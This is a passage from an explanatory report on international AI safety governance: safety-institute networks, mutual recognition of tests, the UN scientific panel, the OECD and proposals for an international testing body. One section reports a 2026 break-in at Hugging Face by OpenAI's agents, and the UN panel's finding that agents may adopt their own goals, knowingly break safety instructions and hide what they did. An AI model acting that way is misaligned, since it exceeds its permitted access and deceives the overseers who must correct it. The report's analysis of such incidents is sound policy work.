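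The sorting is sensible, but it withholds the information the other members would need most. A government that learns about Heron's abilities only after the release can't ask the company to fix them first, and it has lost time it could have used to warn its banks and hospitals. The proposal would help the network get better at testing but give it very little of what it needs to act on a particular model.

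The closest cooperation has been between the British and American institutes, which have tested unreleased models and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together. Adan, Guest and Araujo advised against giving the whole network early access to models. They thought some members might have weaker security. They also thought companies cooperated with the British and American governments partly because those governments had jurisdiction over them, and so had influence that the network lacked.

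National institutes could share more without sharing everything. Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest secure channels like those that national financial-crime units use to exchange information. Canada's institute argues for publishing an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details such as questions about biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. AISI's report on Zero Energy, its simulated company network, came close to this, but it appeared too late for other governments to influence the release of GPT-6 Astra.

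Thurnherr warns that institutes that rely too heavily on each other's work could all make the same mistake. Repeating tests can help catch errors. The three teams in the pilot found theirs only because each had run the same test.

### What a network can and can't replace

The network's greatest advantage is speed. Its members published their first joint results six months after the Seoul summit, and no parliament had to ratify anything first. They send the people who run the tests as well as diplomats. A member can work on what it knows best, such as Kiswahili or network security, and use the others' software for the rest. CSIS expects members to save money by not repeating each other's research. When the United States did not take part in the July 2025 test, the other nine went ahead, whereas a body that needed unanimous agreement might have had to stop.

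The same looseness makes the network unreliable. The United States was still a member and hosted the San Diego meeting, but nobody could have made it join the test. Since its mandate changed, CAISI has also described its membership in national terms. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that, among other things, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Everyone in the network works for a government, whereas an international organisation's staff would at least owe their first duty to the organisation.

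The network's members represent only 35 of the 193 states in the United Nations, even counting every EU country. India, which hosted the 2026 AI summit, is not a member, and neither is China. China's absence matters most for safety because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and the release of an open-weight model can't be undone. Members can download and test these models after release, but they have no Chinese counterpart to contact beforehand, when the developer could still change them.

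Adan, Guest and Araujo proposed three levels of membership to bring in more countries without giving all of them the same access. Core members would be countries with established institutes, and they would have full voting rights and access to everything the network shares. Associate members could join working groups and use some of the shared material, but would not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could be observers and advise on particular projects.

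China could become an associate, or the members could admit a Chinese research body such as the Shanghai AI Lab as an observer. Britain set a precedent by inviting Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley Park. The gain would be modest, because observers and associates would still be excluded from the most important discussions. China might also reject a lower rank than Kenya or Singapore, and an American institute that wants to counter authoritarian influence would be unlikely to agree. In July 2026, the network still had the same ten members.

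The network falls short of an international body mainly because its members have issued no common verdict. Vij and colleagues tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 and kept the results anonymous, so readers can see that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, but not which was which. That was reasonable in an experiment on methods, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to let its hospitals use either model.

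### How far away is mutual recognition?

A network could do much of an international body's work without issuing its own verdicts if its members accepted each other's tests. Under mutual recognition, a developer that passed a test in one country would not have to repeat it in another. CSIS points out that the alternative could become costly if ten jurisdictions each required proof of safety by a different measure.

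Members could accept each other's measurements without accepting the decisions based on them. The AI Office might agree with Britain's finding that Heron succeeded in three of 20 attempts but consider that success rate too dangerous, even if Britain did not. CSIS compares common definitions to a measuring stick on which each country picks the point that suits its tolerance for risk. Agreeing on measurements is more realistic than agreeing on a verdict, because governments rarely let foreigners decide which risks their citizens should run.

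Even so, the AI Office would need to know that both sides defined the test in the same way before it could rely on the British figure, including the model's time limit and whether its safeguards were on. The July 2026 guidance covers some of these details for simple automated tests, but not yet for agents. The Office would also need to see the logs, or trust somebody who had, and the company or the intelligence services might object to sharing them.

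A member that recognised British test results would also need evidence that the British testers were competent. Regular joint tests could provide it. Each institute would test the same model separately and the members would compare the results, as the three teams did with the maths problems in 2024. So far, there is little such evidence. Two of the ten members have no documented experience of running a model in a joint test, and by October 2026 the network had published no new joint test for more than a year. Members would also need a way to suspend recognition if an institute lost its staff or its freedom to publish. The changes at CAISI make this a practical concern.

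Most members also have very little to recognise. An agreement of this kind spares a developer a test that the law would otherwise require, and neither Britain nor the US federal government requires one for frontier models. The EU does require evaluations, and its Code of Practice expects them to be reproducible and to hold up outside the test, so the AI Office could start by deciding which foreign results it would accept as evidence. British tests could then reduce the work a developer must do to comply with EU rules, but the AI Office's tests could not spare developers any required tests in Britain until Britain passes a similar law.

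## What do existing international bodies do about AI safety, and could they test models?

Most countries are outside the international network, and few of them have an institute that could test a frontier model. Several international bodies with different members also address AI safety, but they mostly work with documents. Expert panels summarise other people's published evidence, and the OECD collects companies' reports on their own safety work. Testing means running a model and recording what it does. By early December 2026, no intergovernmental body except the EU's AI Office had publicly reported doing this with advanced models.

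The difference matters when a government has a question about one model. Suppose a health minister in a country without an institute wants to know whether Heron, the invented model from earlier, could break into the country's hospital networks. An expert summary would describe how good such models generally are at hacking, perhaps as of six months ago. A company report would describe how Heron's developer says it checked for the danger. To answer the minister's question, somebody has to build a realistic copy of a hospital network and let Heron attack it.

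### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has set up a panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees can't join. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

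Under the resolution, the panel's members write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need, by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution does not entitle them to demand information from companies or run tests. It also provides no new budget, so the panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

The panel cannot cover military AI, so it has left out military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. National institutes can go much further in this area because they have access to classified records.

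The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. Its findings on evaluation mostly support the critics of company testing. Companies design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

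The panel also thinks many evaluators focus on the model when they should examine the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a bank's software. Testing one agent at a time will also miss problems that arise when several agents interact. This advice is sound, but it makes independent testing harder because outsiders would need access to the surroundings as well as the model.

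The panel admits that the evidence is limited on several questions. AI is lowering the expertise people need to make biological weapons, but scientists don't understand how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence of how well they work. Governments therefore face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they can act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late.

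The panel came closer to judging a particular case in its first thematic brief, which on 21 September assessed the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), summarised the conclusions. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

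This was a form of the fourth task, interpreting a result, though after the harm had happened. It gave governments without their own experts an interpretation from neither OpenAI nor the US government. But the panel has no right to investigate inside OpenAI, as METR and Redwood Research had done for six days. If OpenAI had kept those investigators out and said less in public, the panel would have had less to interpret.

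### Could it work like the climate panel?

Governments have much more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this kind. They help choose its questions, and scientists then write a long report from published research. Governments review the drafts, and representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process usually takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

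The AI panel has no such approval step. Its members decided what went into the preliminary report, which they describe as a broad consensus that doesn't commit every member to every point. Governments argued over how independent the panel should be, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to give some guidance on how the panel was run and to have more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel. They settled on a vague resolution that left the panel's leaders to write its rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC governments decide those rules together.

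| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a main report | Five to seven years | One year |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | The experts |
| Who writes the rules of procedure | Governments | The panel's leaders |
| Shorter reports between main ones | Possible, but governments also approve their summaries | Briefs, at the experts' discretion |

The IPCC's schedule would be too slow for frontier models. If governments had commissioned an IPCC-style report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, it would have been due in late 2028 at the earliest. Line-by-line approval can also weaken the science, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. But a government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dismiss later. No government has approved the AI panel's report line by line, so each can ignore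 the findings it dislikes.

Pouget and colleagues wanted two separate reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments closely involved, and independent scientists would write a faster, annual one about the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The General Assembly chose something close to what they had warned against. Its choice seems to have had advantages too, because a body that needed 195 signatures could hardly have published the September brief within a few months.

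The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an intermediate option, letting an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. A footnote can record an objection without delaying the text. Footnotes would also help address a complaint by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), that the panel smoothed over scientific disagreements it was supposed to document. Forty experts from different fields must have disagreed on some points, and knowing which ones would help a minister decide how cautious to be.

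### The dispute over employers and donors

Critics have worried at least as much about the panel's independence from industry. Oweke counts four members who work mainly for large American technology companies. *Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, along with a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own models.

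These members know things about how companies build AI that academics may not. But Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it, so employees of all three had a possible conflict of interest when the panel assessed OpenAI's accident. The founding resolution requires members to disclose such conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their term, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures.

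The panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues, one of whom sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, object that it doesn't publish the amounts or conditions of the donations, or declarations of its members' interests. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", which naming the donors only partly achieves. The Omidyar Network also has a financial interest in a company that the panel studies, having announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian that the Daily Caller News Foundation quotes.

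The dispute grew in September. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such conflicts don't mean that a donor changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues had stressed in July that they saw no evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and the brief on Hugging Face, published four days before Ahmed's article, was unflattering to OpenAI.

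UN rules require members of the AI panel to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Such rules can stop a donor from dictating text, but they do less about a member who shares an employer's outlook. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing members' interests and the size of each donation, pooling the money, and setting up a standing committee that could exclude a member from a particular decision. The IPCC has a committee to review its members' disclosures but keeps them confidential, while the European Medicines Agency publishes disclosures in a searchable database. The agency's system would suit the AI panel better, because so much AI expertise is in companies with commercial interests.

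The panel's evidence would be a weakness even if every member were perfectly independent. The panel warns that developers test their own models, but Tucker and colleagues point out that its claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. A body that only reviews existing evidence can be no more independent than that evidence, unless it explains how it corrects for the source.

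### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is an older counterpart to the UN panel, with a narrower scope and more technical detail. It deals only with general-purpose AI and its risks. Britain, 28 countries and the EU launched what became the report at the Bletchley summit. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, appeared on 3 February and has 220 pages and 1,451 references. More than 30 countries, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers to it.

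Advisers could comment on the first edition and record dissent, but Britain gave the chair full editorial control. Ireland's representative recorded an objection that the tone was "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues note that the writers relied entirely on published sources and had no way to include classified or proprietary data. If a national institute had privately found that Heron could take over a network, a report written under those rules could not have mentioned it.

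Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel. Kahl's *One Expert, Many Seats* (2026) adds that the British government awarded a £720,000 contract without competition to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, partly because of his role as chair. Bengio also sits on the advisory board of a funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl objects that nothing on the public record shows anyone examining these roles together. Bengio is among the most respected scientists in the field, so it isn't surprising that several bodies wanted him. But governments shouldn't count agreement between the two reports as wholly independent confirmation.

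### What the OECD collects

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gathers information from the companies themselves. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. The OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

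Asking every company the same questions makes it easier to compare them, and a false answer could embarrass a company later. But the OECD doesn't test models to check what the companies write. Heron's developer could truthfully report that it had hired an outside firm to test the model's hacking skills, but leave out that Heron succeeded in three of 20 attempts.

The OECD also maintains a database of AI incidents, which could be a useful check on companies' answers because it doesn't depend on them volunteering the information. If a company described its containment as strong but the database recorded a break-in by one of its agents, a reader would know to ask about the break-in.

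### The new organisation in Shanghai

China has started an intergovernmental organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, and also counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

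China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. That description does not include testing or inspection, and many organisations with similar aims only hold conferences and train officials. The organisation may still matter for evaluation because China does not belong to the international network. The Chinese government has given no public sign that it wants foreign scientists to examine a Chinese model before its release, but if it did want this, it would now have an organisation that could invite them.

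### The UN's meetings in 2026

The General Assembly created the panel together with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Technology companies, academics and civil society groups also took part, according to UN News (2026). Each dialogue lasts two days at most, and its co-chairs write a non-binding summary.

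A day later, a separate commission of the UN's telecommunications agency was due to meet in the same city. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that the head of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda would chair it, and that its members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission has no formal connection with the scientific panel, but people who hear about both may forget which one is meant to be independent of the industry.

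The Security Council took up AI on 23 September 2026, two days after the panel released its brief on Hugging Face. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* describes the Council's open debate on the subject a year earlier, at which Guterres and Bengio spoke. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose binding obligations on states when it finds a threat to international peace. In theory it could order countries to let international testers examine their companies' models. But the United States and China, home to almost all of the leading developers, can each veto such an order.

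Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres urged governments to draw up, by late 2027, a worldwide framework for managing the dangers of AI. His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to press governments to meet the deadline. The most obvious opportunity is the second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These could include an agreement to share test results, though governments could also agree on something much vaguer.

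### What would they need to test a model?

All four bodies lack much the same things, but some would be easier to obtain than others.

| What is missing | Where the bodies stand | Possible remedy | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | None has announced a team of testers | Hire a team or borrow one from national institutes | Donors and national institutes |
| Secure computing | None has announced any for testing frontier models | Test on the developer's premises or through its interface | Donors and developers |
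| Legal mandate | The UN panel analyses existing research; the safety report's writers summarise it; OECD reporting is voluntary; the Shanghai organisation promotes cooperation | A new resolution or agreement | Member states |
| Access to unreleased models | None has a known right to it | Voluntary agreements, then national laws | Developers and their governments |

More funding would solve much of the staffing problem. The UN panel's report lists 21 people in its secretariat, who coordinate, raise funds, handle publicity, edit and act as rapporteurs, many of them on behalf of other UN agencies. If all 193 UN members split the cost of an institute like Britain's AISI equally, each would pay about £340,000 a year. Recruiting engineers would take longer than raising the money, since they could also work for AISI or a leading laboratory, but a small team could start with borrowed staff.

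An international body might not need a fortified data centre either, because it could test models through the developer's interface, as national institutes do. Classified tests would probably have to stay with national institutes even if the international body had a secure room, because governments would hesitate to show their records of biological weapons to a team drawn from dozens of countries.

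Changing a mandate takes longer, but the General Assembly may reconsider the UN panel's terms at its session beginning in September 2027. It might not need to have the panel test models itself. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* proposes strengthening the international network alongside the panel and the dialogue. National institutes could run the tests and publish the results, and the panel could explain them to every government. Its mandate already covers interpreting published results.

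Limited testing could start even sooner, because nobody needs permission to examine an open-weight model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and that their safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as scams on East African mobile payment services. The OECD or the Shanghai organisation could commission local experts to test for these problems if its members agreed. The results would come after release, but they would still help a government decide whether its hospitals or banks should use the model.

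Access to unreleased models is much harder to get. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that laboratories might welcome international testers, because they already submit models to voluntary evaluation and gain a credential to cite and a defence against critics. But they can already get that credential from AISI, which has years of experience and a record of finding flaws that laboratories can fix. A UN body would have to offer something more, perhaps a result that many countries would accept.

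Export controls could prevent even a willing developer from cooperating. The US export directive of June 2026, read literally, would have stopped most members of an international team from testing Fable 5, even in Anthropic's own offices.

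## What is the case for giving an international body more authority?

Outside the EU, no international body has a known right to test an unreleased model. To get one, it would need governments to give up some control over their own companies. They would want good reasons, because international agreements are slow and costly and many problems with AI don't require one. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, tried to work out which problems do. They judged nine areas of policy by four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

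- harm crosses borders;
- companies can move to countries with laxer rules;
- some governments have far less capacity than others;
- national rules are incompatible.

Researchers found strong benefits from working internationally on model evaluation and four other areas: oversight of the companies that supply computing power, tracing where online content comes from, monitoring incidents, and protocols for managing risk. They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, tracing the origins of data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias.

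This is a good argument for international work on evaluation, but not yet for an international authority. Governments can get some of the benefits by comparing methods, as the international network's members do. How much more they need depends on which of the four factors matters most.

### Four reasons to cooperate on evaluation

Someone in one country can use an AI model from a second country to attack a hospital in a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concludes that national regulation may therefore fail to control the risks of AI even within a country's borders.

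A government may also accept too much risk on behalf of people in other countries. Suppose that releasing Heron, the invented model from earlier, would be worth $30 billion to its home country and $10 billion to everyone else, but that criminals using it would probably do $5 billion of damage at home and $45 billion abroad. A home government that counted only its own citizens would see a gain of $25 billion and allow the release, although the world would lose $10 billion. Nobody can estimate such damage this precisely, but such a government would make the same kind of mistake whenever most of the harm falls abroad and most of the profit stays at home.

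A government may also make the opposite mistake and withhold a model that would do foreigners more good than harm. The Europeans who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had no say in that decision either. In both cases the problem is the threshold and the decision on release, not the hacking test, which would give much the same result for anyone who ran it well.

The risk that companies will move is probably less serious for now. Frontier developers depend on huge data centres and scarce staff, which are hard to relocate, and they would still have to follow the EU's AI Act to sell in Europe. Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because a developer could release one from a country with no testing rules and people everywhere could download it. Governments may also weaken their rules just because they fear losing an industry. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation were already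 citing national competitiveness in 2023. If every country with a frontier developer required the same minimum tests, none would gain by dropping them.

Most countries have no institute that could test Heron. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that separate organisations each have to hire the same scarce experts. An international body could test a model once and give every member the result. This calls for a shared service more than an authority, and Britain's AISI could provide much of it. But Britain would then decide which countries received the results and how soon, and a poor country with little to offer in return might wait a long time.

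Companies care most about incompatible rules, because proving a model's safety by a different measure in each country would be expensive. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 and called for common standards for testing models. Their support is useful, but a company can want a common standard either because it would be good or because one weak standard is cheaper to meet than several strict ones.

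### A say for the people who bear the risk

Even if the American and British governments judged every model perfectly, most of the people exposed to the risk would have no say in those judgements. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. A Kenyan whose bank is vulnerable to Heron can't vote for the government that evaluates the model or read a classified test result, and she can't easily sue the developer. If the threshold is set too high, she may lose her savings because of a mistake made abroad.

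This argument from legitimacy rests on the principle that people should have some say in the risks that others impose on them, so it doesn't require international testers to be more skilful. It applies most clearly to the question of how much risk is too much. Whether three successful attacks in 20 attempts is acceptable depends partly on what people value, so a vote or a negotiation is a reasonable way to settle that question, though not the factual question of how many times Heron succeeded.

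An international body would be an imperfect way to give people that say. In the UN General Assembly, a country with 10,000 people has the same vote as India, and many member governments don't answer to their own citizens. Defenders of national authority can add that the American government at least answers to American voters and can enforce its decisions. But Kenya's government is more likely than the American one to think about Kenyan banks, and the present arrangement gives Kenya no formal role.

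Broad representation may also make it harder to agree on the science. Ho and colleagues warn that any expert body on AI faces this trade-off, because the risks are uncertain and controversial, and AI scientists have no long-established discipline, comparable to climate science, to help them resist political pressure. This is a reason to let many countries help set the thresholds but leave the measurements to a smaller group of specialists.

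### Four kinds of institution

"An international body" could mean very different things. Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. The group included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel.

| Institution | What it would do | Precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build agreement among experts on risks and opportunities | The climate panel, IPCC | Little research to draw on; political pressure |
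| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International bodies for aviation, nuclear energy and financial crime | Keeping up with the technology; persuading states to take part |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that lack it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities; poor countries need more than access |
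| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together with computing power and advanced models | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

The UN panel now does roughly the job of the Commission, except that its terms limit it to existing research. The Safety Project would be the most useful of the four for designing and running tests, because it would have engineers and agreements with developers. The Collaborative has less to do with evaluation, but Ho and colleagues suggest that access to its models could be a reward for countries that accept safety rules.

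The Governance Organization comes closest to what supporters of international authority want, and its powers could range from mild to very intrusive. At the mild end, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. Heron's home country would tell the organisation that it requires developers to test for hacking ability. With somewhat more power, the organisation would check that the law exists and perhaps that someone enforces it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, reviews countries in this way. At the far end, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them, and could find out whether a company was training a model that its government had not reported.

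Ho and colleagues also list licences and certificates among the tools for monitoring compliance. A body that could license a model would have real influence over its release, while one that only reviewed national laws would leave that decision to whoever makes it now. People who argue about "an international agency for AI" often have very different levels of authority in mind.

They think the strongest version, a Governance Organization, may be valuable if advanced AI could lead to accidents or misuse on a global scale and individual countries can't defend themselves by technical means. They don't claim that the world needs one. Technical defenses matter here because a country that could protect its hospitals from Heron by installing better software would have less need to control what happens to Heron abroad.

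### What earlier international bodies suggest

In 2020, before frontier models in today's sense existed, Cihon and colleagues drew on history to ask whether countries should govern AI through one central institution or many overlapping ones. Of the six considerations they examined, two favour a central body, two count against it, and two depend on how governments design it.

One argument for giving an international body more authority is that it would have the political power to stop separate bodies from working against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). But HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, so they became a serious problem for the climate treaties. Governments took almost three decades to agree an amendment that dealt with the conflict. Something similar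 could happen in AI if one body encouraged developers to publish their models' weights, to spread the benefits, while another tried to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

The World Trade Organization's rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. An AI body with that much influence could raise standards everywhere, but it could also discourage other bodies from trying something better.

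Giving one body more authority could also reduce the cost of taking part. Hundreds of environmental agreements have produced what lawyers call "treaty congestion", in which governments have to send delegates to many meetings and file many reports. Rich countries can afford this more easily than poor ones or campaign groups. In 2026 an official from a small country who wanted to follow AI safety would have had to keep up with the UN panel and dialogue, the OECD, the new organisation in Shanghai and a series of summits, and would still not have been in the international network.

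When there are many bodies, governments can also choose the one that suits them, which scholars call forum shopping. Cihon and colleagues found that this can help or hurt. When poorer countries raised intellectual property at a UN trade body, richer ones moved the issue to other organisations and eventually to the WTO, where they got more of what they wanted. But campaigners against landmines left a slow forum for a new one, which produced a treaty banning the weapons. It is also uncertain how well separate bodies would coordinate. Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but it took decades.

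The two points against a central body are that it may be slow and brittle and that it has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one could be a "fate worse than fragmentation", because a failed institution can block better ones. They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own. Their historical examples are illustrations rather than a systematic sample, so they show what can go wrong but are weaker evidence of how often it does.

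By their tests, the record since 2020 is mixed. The members of the international network have coordinated on methods, and their guidance and the UN panel's advice don't obviously conflict. But the most important gap remains, because nobody tests frontier models before their release on behalf of countries that can't do so themselves.

### Would it be too slow, too political or too easy to infiltrate?

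The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Larger memberships slow negotiations further. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%, while in the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. AI models went from taking over AISI's small test network to taking over its hardest one in less than eight months of 2026. A treaty that named particular tests would be out of date before countries ratified it.

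The best reply to the worry that an international body would work slowly is that states don't need to negotiate the tests. A treaty could settle slow-changing matters such as who pays, who votes and what access inspectors get, and let technical staff rewrite the tests every month. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and clauses under which rules expire unless members renew them. Ho and colleagues would let a small group of countries with frontier developers or relevant expertise deal with urgent risks first and bring in other countries later. These proposals answer the worry well, but they do less to shorten the time needed to set up the body, and a small founding group would lack some of the legitimacy that is one reason to create it.

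Politics could also distort an international body's findings. A country with a large AI industry would want mild conclusions about its own models, and a rival might want harsh ones. Companies could apply pressure too, and a single powerful body would let them focus their lobbying in one place. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They also point out that having many bodies isn't reliable protection, because powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to all of them.

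Ho and colleagues want a clear buffer between the experts who assess risks and the governments that act on them. Countries from every region would sit on the main decision-making bodies, and scientists would hold the majority in the working groups. This wouldn't remove political influence, but national institutes are more vulnerable to it. One administration changed the American institute's mandate and stopped most of its public reports. To do the same to an international body, an administration would have to persuade or outvote the other members, though a country that paid most of the budget could still threaten to stop paying.

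An international body would have difficulty finding staff because so few people can do this work. Every researcher who joined it would leave a national institute, an independent evaluator or a developer, and safety research may be more useful close to where a company builds its models. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both a developer and the international project. This could work well for a research project, but it would be a poor solution for a body that judges companies because it would bring a conflict of interest inside. Borrowing staff from national institutes would be safer. Pooling staff might reduce the total number of testers the world needs, but only if countries use the shared results instead of repeating every test themselves.

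Developers may worry most about leaks. Someone with enough access to a model might copy its weights, imitate it by collecting its answers, or learn how the company built it. A staff drawn from dozens of countries would include people whose governments would be eager to have that information. But different kinds of work need different access. Ho and colleagues argue that an interface is enough for developing tests and attacking a model's safeguards. Studying a model's internal workings requires the weights, but researchers can often do this on older and less sensitive models. The body could also divide its information so that no employee saw all of it. These points answer the worry about leaks convincingly for many tests, but less so for those that need white-box access to the newest model.

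### What if the United States and China refuse?

In September 2026, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, Aguirre reports. Chinese leaders have been more willing to talk about global governance, but they haven't publicly offered to open unreleased models to inspection. An international body with authority over every country except the United States and China would cover very few frontier models.

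Cihon and colleagues describe the problem as a choice between broad membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement left out most binding obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The agreement gained broad membership but had weak rules, and the United States still left. A strict AI agreement might attract only countries with no frontier developers, while one that both great powers would sign might require almost nothing of them.

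Each great power would also worry that the other was cheating, or that inspectors would pass its secrets to the other side. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over inspections are always difficult and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention. They see some hope because advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, which is hard to hide, and because automated monitoring could check a training run without revealing its details.

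Supporters of an international body have three main replies. The first is that countries sometimes follow rules they had no part in making. For example, many states that aren't full members of the Financial Action Task Force still adopt its standards because they think it is in their own interest. A common standard for testing AI could spread the same way if banks, insurers and hospitals began to ask for it.

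Other countries could also put pressure on the two great powers. Ho and colleagues suggest that states might restrict imports of AI from countries that the organisation hasn't certified, or limit access to computing power to countries that take part. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads, wants every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, without waiting for an international body. The EU's market alone is large enough to matter to developers. But a country that bans the best American models also harms its own businesses, so developers might reasonably expect the countries imposing bans to give in first.

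A narrower agreement seems more promising. Cihon and colleagues mention proposals to split military AI into several small treaties, so that powerful states could join some without accepting them all. For evaluation, the United States and China might start by telling each other about serious incidents, since both would want to keep a model that had escaped its developer's control out of their power grids. They could add a common test for that danger later. This would be much more limited than an agency with inspectors. Even so, both governments would have to want it, and none of the three replies solves that problem.

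### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

Two texts that governments produced within seven weeks show how far some of them are willing to go in giving an international body more authority. The leaders of Norway and Finland launched the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, at the UN on 21 September. In its most ambitious request, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

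Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the second text in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands calls it a "declaration" (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), while the Élysée calls it a "call" (*Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). It is longer and more detailed than the first, and companies signed it alongside governments. It creates no new institution and relies on national authorities, independent evaluators and shared methods.

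| Task | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
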